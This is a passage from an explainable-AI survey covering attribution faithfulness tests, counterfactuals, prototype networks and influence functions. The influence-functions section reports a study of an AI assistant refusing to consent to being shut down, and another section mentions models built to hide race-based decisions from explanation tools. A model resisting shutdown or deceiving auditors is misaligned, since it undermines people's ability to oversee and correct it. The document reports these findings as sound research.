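The gull model's inputs are named features, such as a hooked beak, that a person or another program has already identified in the photograph. A real image network receives pixels. Its heat map may highlight the beak without showing whether the network responded to the hook, the yellow colour, a red spot or the sharp edge against the sky, because these are all in the same place. A birdwatcher will probably think of the hook, but that concept comes from the birdwatcher, not the attribution. Words have the same problem, since a high score for "bank" doesn't show whether the model treated it as a lender or a riverside.

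Some properties have no specific location in the input. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so the presence or absence of particular patches can't express the rule. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in Integrated Gradients, which doesn't address the interactions between input features or the logic the network applies to them. An attribution can show which parts of the input mattered to the model's output, but not what the model detected there.

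## Testing whether attributions are faithful to the model

Readers can check an attribution for the gull model against its formula, but there is no list of correct scores for a trained network. Comparing the network's attributions with human annotations measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Researchers therefore change the input features that an attribution marks as important and check whether the output changes, as it should if those features really drive it.

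### Data with known causes

One way to address the lack of known correct attributions is to build data in which the causes of the label are known. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) uses a constructed dataset with 16 input features, in which a hidden number determines the label. Only four of the features depend on that number, so a good attribution should rank those four first.

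Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, did something similar with photographs. They placed a picture from one group of classes, such as an espresso, beside a picture from a second group, such as a baboon, and always took the label from the first group. A network can only do well by relying on the espresso, so the correct heat map covers it.

But this kind of answer key describes the data, and an attribution can differ from it while still describing the model correctly. Yona and Greenfeld's network reached a test accuracy of about 77%, so it had not learned the rule perfectly. A heat map that highlighted the baboon might have correctly shown that the network was mistakenly relying on it.

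Even when the model is known, comparing an explanation with it can be too coarse a test. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) considers a linear model with coefficients 0.7 and 0.3. The usual agreement measures check only the order and signs of the scores, so any explanation would get the same mark if the coefficients were 0.5 and 0.3, although the first input feature would then matter much less relative to the second.

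### Deletion and insertion curves

Deletion and insertion curves need no answer key. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, credit Petsiuk and colleagues with popularising them. For deletion, the experimenter removes the input feature with the highest score, runs the model, removes the next one, and continues until nothing is left. With sₖ for the output after k removals and d for the number of input features, the result is the area under the curve:

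area = (1/d) Σₖ (sₖ₋₁ + sₖ)/2, for k = 1 to d

In the deletion test, removing the features that a faithful attribution ranks highest should make the model's output fall early, so a smaller area under the output curve is better. The insertion test starts from an empty input and restores the features in the same order, so a larger area is better.

For the gull photograph (1,1,1), the Shapley values rank the water first, then the beak, then the back. Deleting in that order gives outputs of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, and an area of 0.33. The reverse order gives 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0, and an area of 0.6, which is worse. Deletion cannot separate every pair of rankings, since swapping the water and the beak also gives 0.33. Insertion separates these two, with 0.6 for water first and 0.53 for beak first.

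Both tests use only the order of the scores, so an attribution of 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04 would get the same result as the Shapley values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

### Inputs unlike anything in training

Like marginal Shapley values, deletion has the drawback of running the network on inputs unlike any it was trained on. The output may then drop because the deletion removed information the network was using, or simply because the altered image is unusual.

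Hooker and colleagues measured how much accuracy a network can lose because damaged images are unfamiliar to it. Their network correctly classified 76.68% of test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The damaged images still contained most of the useful information, so most of the original drop came from their unfamiliarity.

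The choice of replacement therefore matters, and Poolpol and colleagues tested its effect on a medical task. They used 1,022 breast MRI samples labelled as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant lesion, and kept 116 for testing. Their model was a vision transformer, a network that cuts images into patches and computes how much each patch should draw on the others. They removed patches in four ways. Three replaced the patch with black, white or the scan's lowest intensity, and the fourth masked it inside the transformer, which required no replacement value. They applied the deletion test in steps of 5%.

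| Deletion area (lower is better) | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Internal masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-SAM both combine gradients with the transformer's attention weights. Every method scored about the same as a random order when tested with black patches, but the same heat maps were clearly better than random when tested with internal masking. A hospital that tested only with black patches might have concluded that none of the methods worked.

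Poolpol and colleagues conclude that rankings depend strongly on the protocol, but their deletion results support a narrower claim. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout were the top two methods in all four columns of results. Their order changed, but their confidence intervals overlapped. Grad-CAM scored slightly higher on insertion (0.637 to 0.621), while Gradient Attention Rollout did slightly better over the first 30% of deletions. HiResCAM was designed to be more faithful than Grad-CAM but did worse in every column.

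The study also found that it is unfair to compare heat maps that explain one class, such as "malignant", with maps made only from attention weights, which are the same for every class. When the researchers averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its deletion area under internal masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random baseline of 0.512, so much of its advantage had come from explaining a specific class.

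The results come from one task and one model, which was right only 57% of the time. Poolpol and colleagues rightly reply that an explanation should be faithful to a poor model too, but the methods could rank differently on a better model.

### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues' own solution to the unfamiliarity problem is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It has three steps:

1. Compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
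2. In each image, replace a chosen share of the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images and measure their accuracy on the altered test images.

The more accuracy falls when the highest-ranked features are removed, the better the attribution. Hooker and colleagues showed why retraining helps by using a dataset with 16 input features and the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until 75% of the features were gone and the useful ones began to be removed.

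They then tested 18 attribution methods on three collections of photographs, training five networks for each condition. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient) did no better than a random ranking. Two methods that combine many noisy gradient maps, VarGrad and a squared version of SmoothGrad, did far better. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than a single map.

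Besides taking more computing time, ROAR tests a retrained network rather than the one the attribution explains. Suppose a classifier of film reviews relies on "superb" and ignores "wonderful", and the two words usually appear together. An attribution that highlights "superb" is correct, but when that word is removed, the retrained network can learn to use "wonderful" instead. Accuracy then hardly falls, and the correct attribution looks wrong. Hooker and colleagues recognise that redundant inputs can hide an effect in this way, and they recommend removing several shares of the input and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy.

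*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) reports a more serious problem with ROAR. Blurring attribution maps with a fixed filter improved their ROAR scores in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring cannot add any information about the network. Replacing each value with the largest one nearby improved the scores in 74 of 81. ROAD, a later variant of ROAR that removes pixels differently, had the same bias. Many of the individual differences were small.

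The likely reason is the shape of the holes. A network can often recognize a picture with scattered pixels missing, but not one with a large piece missing. One test removed parts of bird photographs without regard to what the original network used. Retrained networks were right 71% of the time when a random half of the pixels was gone, but only 28% when a random rectangle of the same area was gone.

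Song and colleagues also prove that an attribution map can improve its ROAR score while losing all its information about the model. In their example, there are two features and the label always equals the first. One map marks whichever feature the model relies on, so it sometimes marks the second. Another map always marks the first feature, regardless of the model, and gets the better ROAR score because removing that feature always removes what determines the label. ROAR therefore partly measures which features are informative in the data, and these can differ from the features the model uses.

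### Infidelity

Deletion and ROAR use only the ranking of the input features. Yeh and colleagues' measure, which they introduced in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), also tests the sizes of the scores. It treats an attribution φ as a prediction of how far the output will drop when a random change I is subtracted from the input:

infidelity = E[ (Σᵢ φᵢIᵢ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])² ]

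The sum is the predicted drop and the square bracket is the actual drop. The result is the average squared error, so lower is better.

Suppose the changes remove one of the gull model's input features at a time, each equally often. The occlusion scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2 predict every drop exactly, so their infidelity is zero. The Shapley values are off by 0.1 for both the beak and the back, so their infidelity is about 0.007. If the only change instead removes all three features together, the occlusion scores predict a drop of 1.2 when the actual drop is 1, which gives an infidelity of 0.04. The Shapley values predict this drop exactly, so their infidelity is zero.

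Yeh and colleagues showed that many existing attribution methods each have the lowest possible infidelity for some choice of changes to the input. Infidelity can therefore identify the best method only after someone decides which changes matter. If those changes produce unrealistic inputs, infidelity has the same weakness as deletion.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Some explanations select a set of input features, called a rationale, without giving each one a score. For these, DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures in 2020 as part of ERASER, a benchmark for language models. Shanklin and colleagues give the formulas for a rationale R:

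sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x with R removed)

A good rationale has low sufficiency, which means it nearly preserves the output on its own, and high comprehensiveness, which means the output depends on it.

These two measures can reverse a ranking even without noise. For example, a model might score film reviews with 0.6 max(x₁, x₂) + 0.4x₃, where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1 if the review contains "superb", "wonderful" and "moving", respectively, and 0 otherwise. A review with all three words scores 1.

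| Rationale | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|
| {x₁} | 0.4 | 0 |
| {x₃} | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| {x₁, x₃} | 0 | 0.4 |
| {x₁, x₂} | 0.4 | 0.6 |

"Superb" alone preserves more of the score than "moving" does, so {x₁} has better sufficiency than {x₃}. But {x₃} has better comprehensiveness, because removing "superb" changes nothing while "wonderful" remains. The same conflict occurs between the two pairs in the table, where {x₁, x₃} has better sufficiency and {x₁, x₂} has better comprehensiveness.

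DeYoung and colleagues also average each measure over several lengths, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%. In this example, the conflict remains after averaging over the first word and the first two words. The ranking x₁, x₃, x₂ averages 0.2 on both measures, while x₃, x₁, x₂ averages 0.3 on sufficiency and 0.4 on comprehensiveness.

Results reported under the same name may measure different quantities. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) reports both measures as changes in accuracy instead of changes in a score. An input feature that changes the score without changing any decision then has no effect on either measure, as would happen with the grey back in the gull photograph.

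### Comparing with a random network

A different kind of test changes the model and leaves the input alone. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a heat map that looks the same for a trained network and a random one cannot reveal what the network learned. They ran two tests:

- **Randomising the weights:** starting at the output, they replaced each layer's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, and compared every new heat map with the original. They also randomised single layers separately.
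- **Randomising the labels:** they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. They then compared its heat maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network. Its maps barely changed even when every layer was random. The same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM's map by the one from guided backpropagation. The maps from both guided methods resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without using any model.

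Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input had mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised many layers, but the signs of the scores were scrambled almost at once. Both methods multiply by the input, so the input image stays visible in the map whatever the weights are. Someone judging by eye could easily have mistaken a map from a network trained on random labels for a real explanation.

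Yona and Greenfeld dispute the conclusion about guided backpropagation. When a picture contains only a handwritten digit, a trained network and a random one may both respond to the digit because nothing else is there. Similar maps would then be due more to the picture than to the method. They designed tasks in which the two networks should differ, such as the paired photographs and spotting digits with the bottom half missing. On these tasks, the maps from both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient changed clearly when a random network replaced the trained one. On the tasks with several objects, both methods also highlighted the correct object.

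This refutes the strong claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. But for ordinary photographs, a user still cannot tell the method's map from one that an untrained network would produce. Yona and Greenfeld accept the basic idea of the test but consider it too weak to rank methods, since both of their methods passed.

The test has since become fairly routine. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies it to networks that locate and name objects, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses it to check a new type of image classifier.

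*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many methods for explaining networks, from attributions to sparse autoencoders, produce false discoveries on random networks. It concludes that researchers should test an explanation against explicit alternative hypotheses about the computation. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain activity that seemed related to the people's emotions, because it made thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance.

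The proposed test works as follows. Choose a number that measures how well the explanation fits, such as the correlation between attribution scores and the actual effects of changing the inputs. Compute it for the trained network and for B randomised ones. Then

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that fit at least as well) / (B + 1).

If the trained network beats all 20 randomised networks, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. If two of them match it, p is 3/21, or about 0.14, and chance remains a reasonable explanation. An experimenter could also randomise only a single block of layers or use a half-trained network, and each of these comparisons tests a different hypothesis.

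The paper's own experiments test probes rather than attributions. Probes are small classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT detected whether a film review was positive much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. Comparing the probes only with guessing would have suggested that they were detecting something BERT had learned in training, when the information was already available in the words.

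The paper acknowledges that beating random networks is a weak test. It also raises a deeper problem, which is that several incompatible explanations may fit equally well. In its example, either of two components is enough to switch on a system's output, so keeping either one alone preserves the system's behaviour. Reporting only one of them as the explanation would be arbitrary. The paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, or running further experiments to distinguish between them. In the example, forcing each component on by itself shows that both are connected to the output.

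### Models that agree on real data

A Rashomon set is a group of models that perform about equally well but may work differently. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) points out that the usual faithfulness measures assess one model at a time or require a known answer. Rawal and colleagues used a Rashomon set to check the measures.

The researchers rebuilt the attack on LIME and SHAP described earlier, with models that decided real cases by race or gender but relied on harmless "foil" features when given artificial inputs. They then wrote explanations by hand, some naming the protected feature as most important and others naming a foil. A good measure should give higher scores to the explanations that name the protected feature.

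The ten comparisons used data on credit, reoffending and crime rates. A measure of how much the output changes when the top-ranked input feature changes was wrong in three of them. A companion measure, based on changing the lowest-ranked features, was wrong in seven. Both measures test the model on artificial inputs, so the attack that makes the explanation misleading also makes these measures unreliable.

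Rawal and colleagues' own measure, AXE, made no mistakes. For each case, it takes the features that the explanation ranks highest, finds the real cases most similar on those features, and checks whether the model's decisions on them predict its decision on the original case. AXE never creates artificial inputs, so this attack cannot affect it.

AXE has a different weakness, which conditional Shapley values share. AXE would give a perfect score to an explanation that named a copyright tag found on exactly the photographs the model classifies as horses, even if the model did not use the tag.

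### Unreliable measures or different questions

Some researchers have concluded from such results that the measures cannot be trusted. Shanklin and colleagues quote a 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, which found that some measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". They also cite Tomsett and colleagues, who in 2020 applied reliability tests from psychology to measures for heat maps and found that these measures do not all assess the same notion of fidelity.

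Shanklin and colleagues interpret a faithfulness test differently, as three choices: which comparisons to make, how to assess the model's response to each, and how to combine the assessments into one number.

| Test | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes to the input | Squared error of the predicted drop | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of input features set to the baseline | Actual drop, paired with the sum of the set's scores | Correlation |
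| Comprehensiveness | The input without the rationale | Drop in output, high is better | One comparison only |
| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | Drop in output, low is better | One comparison only |
| Insertion | Top-ranked features restored in turn | Output, high is better | Mean |

ROAR does not fit this scheme because it changes the model as well as the input. In the other tests, each set of choices corresponds to a different possible meaning of an explanation, as with the two readings of a highlighted "superb".

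Each view is right about some of the evidence. The conflict between {x₁} and {x₃} comes from exact arithmetic on a known formula, so better measurement could not remove it. But the fall to 0.5% accuracy on damaged photographs and the advantage of blurred maps under ROAR are failures of measurement, because they distort the quantity the test is meant to measure. Tomsett and colleagues' finding is compatible with either view.

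A user who gets conflicting results from different tests can repeat one test with a different replacement value. If the result changes a great deal, as it did between black patches and internal masking in the MRI study, the measurement is suspect. If each test is stable and they still disagree, the user has to decide what claim the explanation is meant to express. The two cases are not always separable, and Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the choice of replacement is a matter of measurement or part of the claim.

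Faithfulness measures can also inform the choice of training method, not just the choice of explanation method. Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, used them to compare ways of training an image classifier. They suggest that developers who need trustworthy models should consider contrastive training, which teaches a network to group similar images together, partly because its heat maps scored as more faithful. Their advice therefore depends partly on how well the measures capture faithfulness.

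### Credit-denial notices

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the three choices must be justified by how the explanation will be used, and they take as an example the notices that American lenders send to rejected applicants. The official interpretation of the rules requires the stated reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, but it does not prescribe one method for selecting those reasons.

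Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method based on Shapley values. It groups related input features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with a reference profile that the bank would approve. It then uses Shapley values to divide the difference in their scores among the factors, and the notice lists the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that choosing factors this way is equivalent to choosing the notice that scores best on a version of faithfulness correlation.

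Shanklin and colleagues examine two choices in the bank's method. One is the reference profile, which serves as the baseline. The bank's illustration uses a strong applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile of every input feature. Shanklin and colleagues think a profile close to the approval threshold, which the method also allows, is easier to justify, because the notice should explain why the applicant was not approved rather than why they fell short of a strong applicant. One of the regulator's examples also compares applicants with people who only just passed.

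The other choice, how to treat interactions, is harder to settle. In their example, a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to the applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally between the two interacting factors, giving each 2, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the figure for credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

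Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would work in this case but fail in another. Suppose a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking would attribute none of the penalty to either factor, and the notice might omit both. The law does not specify which of the two rankings to use. A lender that uses Shapley values would have to argue that dividing responsibility for the score among the factors matters more in a notice than showing the applicant the most useful correction.

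## Explaining by counterfactuals, prototypes and training examples

A rejected loan applicant may care more about what would have led to an approval than about how much each factor contributed to the rejection. A counterfactual shows this with a changed input that is close to the original but receives a different output. Prototypes and influence functions also explain with cases instead of a list of scores. Prototypes are parts of training images that a network compares with a new image, and influence functions are used to find the training examples that contributed to an output.

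### How a program finds a counterfactual

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactuals as explanations for people affected by automated decisions. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 and explains that it would have granted the loan if the applicant had earned £45,000. The applicant can use this information without understanding the model, and the bank does not have to reveal how the model works.

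The search for a counterfactual keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the input x′ to minimise

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term measures how far the model's output is from the desired output y′. The second is the distance between the new input and the original x. The program raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. It repeats the search from several random starting points, which can lead to different solutions.

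For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input feature k, a measure of how much it usually varies. A change therefore costs less in a feature that varies widely. Adding up absolute differences also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

The choice of distance strongly affects which counterfactuals the search finds. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade average and their score on the LSAT, the admission test. They then searched for changes to each student's data that would produce an average prediction. With plain squared distances, the search assigned fractional values to race. Even when the researchers restricted race to the two values in the data, the search changed one student's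 grade average from 2.7 to an impossible 8.4. With the distance above, grade averages stayed the same and the counterfactuals were simple, such as "If your LSAT was 34.0".

The counterfactuals for both Black students among the five examples also changed their race to white, which is evidence that the network used race. The counterfactuals for the three white students did not change their race, although the same network scored them. An input may therefore matter to the model even when a counterfactual leaves it unchanged.

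### Several counterfactuals for one output

For the gull photograph (1,1,1), removing either the water or the hooked beak flips the decision, but removing the grey back does not. If distance is the number of inputs changed, there are two equally close counterfactuals:

- Without the water background, the model would not have classified the photograph as a gull.
- Without the hooked beak, the model would not have classified the photograph as a gull.

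Both statements are true, but a developer who saw only the one about the beak might think the model was sound. The one about the water reveals the shortcut. A program that returns a single counterfactual would return one of them arbitrarily, and a company free to choose could publish the harmless one. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals. A model with hundreds of inputs may have far too many to list, so somebody still has to select which ones to show.

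Mistakes can be easier to diagnose. For the gull on a lawn, (0,1,1), adding water is the only single change that produces the decision "gull". Even a full set of counterfactuals shows only what would flip a decision. To show which inputs guarantee it, a later section uses sufficient reasons.

### Realistic changes and possible actions

A close input with the right output can still be useless as an explanation. The same kind of search produces adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough for a network to classify them differently. Wachter and colleagues point out that these are also counterfactuals. They conclude that a counterfactual has to be a possible input as well as a close one, and that more research is needed before counterfactuals can reliably explain how images are classified. The gull model has the same problem if its inputs can take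 any value, because the search could stop at a water background of just under 0.4.

A useful counterfactual may also have to describe a change the person could make. An applicant can try to earn more but cannot become younger. A program can hold inputs such as age fixed when it generates counterfactuals, although one that changes someone's race is still valuable as grounds for contesting the decision.

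Changing one fact about a person also tends to change others. An applicant who changes jobs to earn £45,000 will have spent less time with their employer, and a model that uses both income and time with employer might refuse them again. The formula does not account for such connections. Wachter and colleagues defend this for people checking their records, since an error in one entry need not affect the others, and they note that accurate causal models are difficult to build. That defence is weaker when the counterfactual is used as advice.

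When a counterfactual changes a value in a table, the applicant can see from the column heading that the change concerns income. When it changes a photograph, the viewer has to name the difference. If replacing the sea with a lawn flips the decision, the viewer will probably say "water", but the network may have responded to the colour blue or to the horizon.

### Classifying by resemblance

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built an image classifier that compares parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs. The comparisons determine its output, so their network, ProtoPNet, is meant to be interpretable by design. It classifies a bird in four steps:

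1. A convolutional network turns the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each described by a list of numbers.
2. Each prototype is a list of the same length. The program computes the squared distance d² between the prototype and every cell, and turns it into a similarity with the formula log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant.
3. The program keeps each prototype's highest similarity anywhere on the grid.
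4. For each species, it multiplies the similarities by weights and adds them up. The species with the highest total wins.

If ε is negligible, a squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of 0.7, and a squared distance of 0.01 gives 4.6. In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head matched one prototype of that species with a similarity of 6.5, and the wing matched another with 4.4. If both weights are 1, these matches add 10.9 to the species' total.

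Training ProtoPNet pulls the cells of each image towards the prototypes of its own species and away from the others. The program then replaces every prototype with the nearest cell from a training image of the same species, so each prototype can be illustrated with a real photograph. On a dataset of 200 bird species, with ten prototypes each, ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same network without prototypes, and was more accurate with some networks.

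Chen and colleagues found that a prototype usually shows background if its closest training patches come from a mixture of species, and a program can remove such prototypes. But in the Waterbirds data, this check would probably keep a patch of water, because most similar patches come from photographs of waterbirds. Keeping it would be right, because the patch would show that the model uses water as a shortcut for identifying waterbirds.

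### When the network's similarity differs from a person's

The phrase "this looks like that" suggests to viewers that the network measures similarity as they do. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested that assumption in both directions in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, using three ProtoPNets trained on the bird photographs.

First, they looked for patches that the network rates as similar but people do not. They added noise too faint for people to see, changing no pixel by more than 8 out of 255. The network then matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's stomach, and gave this match a higher similarity score than it had given the real head. It still classified the bird correctly.

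Then they looked for patches that people find similar but the network does not. They compressed the images of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEGs and trained new networks on the mixture. A test image without the compression looked almost the same to a person, but its similarity to the prototype fell sharply. The networks had partly learned to recognise compression artefacts.

The noise experiment required a deliberate attack, so it reveals little about ordinary photographs. The JPEG experiment is more worrying because hospitals, for example, often combine images from different machines. ProtoPNet's explanation would show one bird's head beside another without showing that the compression mattered. The similarity scores are faithful in that the network does add them up, but the viewer has to infer what concept the two patches share and may get it wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues found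 that training on altered images made the networks more robust but less accurate.

Most later designs do not ensure that the network and the viewer agree about what is similar. *Decoupling Deep Learning for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2022) describes several of them. Gen-ProtoPNet allows prototypes to cover more than one cell, XProtoNet lets their position and size vary, and NP-ProtoPNet also uses resemblances that count against a class. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) comes closer to addressing the problem by adding a second method that explains the learned prototypes. A later section covers user studies of whether people can use prototypes to judge a model.

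### Influence functions

ProtoPNet shows training images that the network compares with the new one. A training example can also affect an output by having shaped the model's weights. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted from statistics, estimate how the loss on an output would change if one training example had counted slightly more. The loss L measures how far a prediction is from the correct answer. For a training example z and a test example t,

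I(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. ∇L(z) is the gradient of the training example's loss with respect to the model's weights, which determines the direction in which the example pulls them. The Hessian, H, describes how the average training loss curves around the current weights. Multiplying by its inverse accounts for how strongly the rest of the training data resists the pull. ∇L(t) converts the resulting change in the weights into a change in the loss on the test example. If I is negative, giving the training example more weight in the training loss would improve the prediction. Removing one of n examples is the same as changing its weight by −1/n, so the estimated effect of removal is −I/n.

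A simple model that predicts the same beak length for every gull has one weight, θ, and its loss for a gull with a beak of z centimetres is ½(θ − z)². Training on 100 gulls with an average beak length of 3 cm sets θ to 3, and H is 1. For a test gull with a 4 cm beak, the gradient is 3 − 4 = −1. For a training gull with a 6 cm beak, it is −3, so I = −(−1)(1)(−3) = −3. The formula predicts that removing the 6 cm gull would raise the test loss by 0.03. Retraining without it raises the loss by 0.031.

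A training example that influences a model's prediction may surprise the viewer. Koh and Liang trained a classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and found a training image of a 7 that lowered the model's confidence that another 7 was a 7, an effect that a search for similar images would have missed.

### Fragile estimates in deep networks

The derivation of influence functions assumes that the training loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Deep networks usually violate both assumptions. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared influence estimates with the results of actual retraining. For a tiny network trained on flower measurements, the rank correlation between the two was 0.97 when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 when it did not. Widening the network's layers from 8 neurons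 to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. The estimates were also less accurate for deeper networks, and their accuracy varied with the test example.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) replied in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that retraining is the wrong comparison. A deep network retrained from a random start can end up with very different weights for reasons unrelated to the missing example. Influence functions instead approximate how the current network would adjust to losing the example while keeping its weights and predictions close to their current values. Bae and colleagues found that the estimates matched this adjustment well on a wide range of tasks.

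Their reply makes influence functions more credible for finding mislabelled data, but it does not help someone who wants to know whether a model would still have written a certain sentence if it had been trained without a certain book.

### Influence functions on language models

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used a faster approximation of H to apply the method to models with up to 52 billion weights. One output they studied was an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the 20 most influential training passages shared words with the refusal, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest model, the most influential passages included a scene in which a spaceship's computer pleads with its crew and a story about a man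 trying to survive in a desert.

Grosse and colleagues describe the passages' common theme as a desire to go on living or operating, but this is their interpretation rather than an output of the formula. They searched only a fraction of the training data and validated their estimates against Bae and colleagues' quantity, not against retraining.

Scale has since become less of an obstacle. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports retrieving influential examples for a model with 8 billion weights from more than 160 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text, without first sampling the text. Accuracy is still in doubt. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found poor results in most settings in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*. They blamed errors in approximating H, uncertainty about whether training had converged,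 and the possibility that a model's weights can change without changing its behaviour. In June 2026, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues still called finding the most influential training data "a fundamental open problem" in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues ran the most direct test of what influential examples contain in *Under the Influence* (2026). They removed every sentence they could find that showed a certain grammatical pattern or mentioned a certain fact, then trained a second model on the rest. When only the model trained on all the data had learned the pattern or fact, they checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences highly. They tried three approximations of H and looked at the top ten sentences for each query.

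For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten sentences showed the right pattern. For sentences such as "The boy hurt himself", the best figure was 30%, while an ordinary keyword search scored 100%. For facts, such as Paris being the capital of France, the figure was 35% with one collection of texts and 26% with Wikipedia. Many of the sentences that lacked the right pattern were still relevant, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for "the boy hurt himself". For facts, 66% of the top Wikipedia sentences mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both.

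These results come from small models, each trained once. They also rely on comparing a correct sentence with an incorrect one, which a user often cannot do. But they show that a reader could easily be wrong to assume that an influential passage taught the model the fact in question.

Ranking training examples by influence can be useful even when individual examples are hard to interpret. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on datasets that mixed harmless examples with an equal number of harmful ones, such as bad medical advice. This training made the models behave badly more generally. Removing the highest-ranked examples and retraining substantially reduced the bad behaviour, including when the examples were ranked using ordinary influence functions.

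Kowal and colleagues' own method did best at this. It replaces the loss on one test output with the activation of a concept vector, a direction in a layer's activations that is taken to represent a concept such as "evil". Ordinary influence functions tend to favour training passages that share wording with the output, while using the concept vector favours passages related in meaning. The user therefore has to name the concept before the search, and the ranking depends on whether the vector really represents it.

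## Finding human concepts inside a trained network

Kowal and colleagues' search depends on how well its vector represents "evil", and any method that looks for a human concept in a network's activations has a similar limit. Some methods check whether a single unit responds to the concept, while others look for a direction in a whole layer. Both need people to supply the concept, usually as labelled examples. In *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025) call these symbolic concepts and distinguish them from groups of similar samples that a program extracts from the network automatically, which may not match anything people have a word for.

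### Naming single units

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, gave names to individual units of image networks. A unit here is one channel of a convolutional layer. They combined several image collections into one, called Broden, with labels for nearly 1,200 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and their parts. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels that show the concept. The method has five steps:

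1. Run the network on every image and record the unit's activation at every position.
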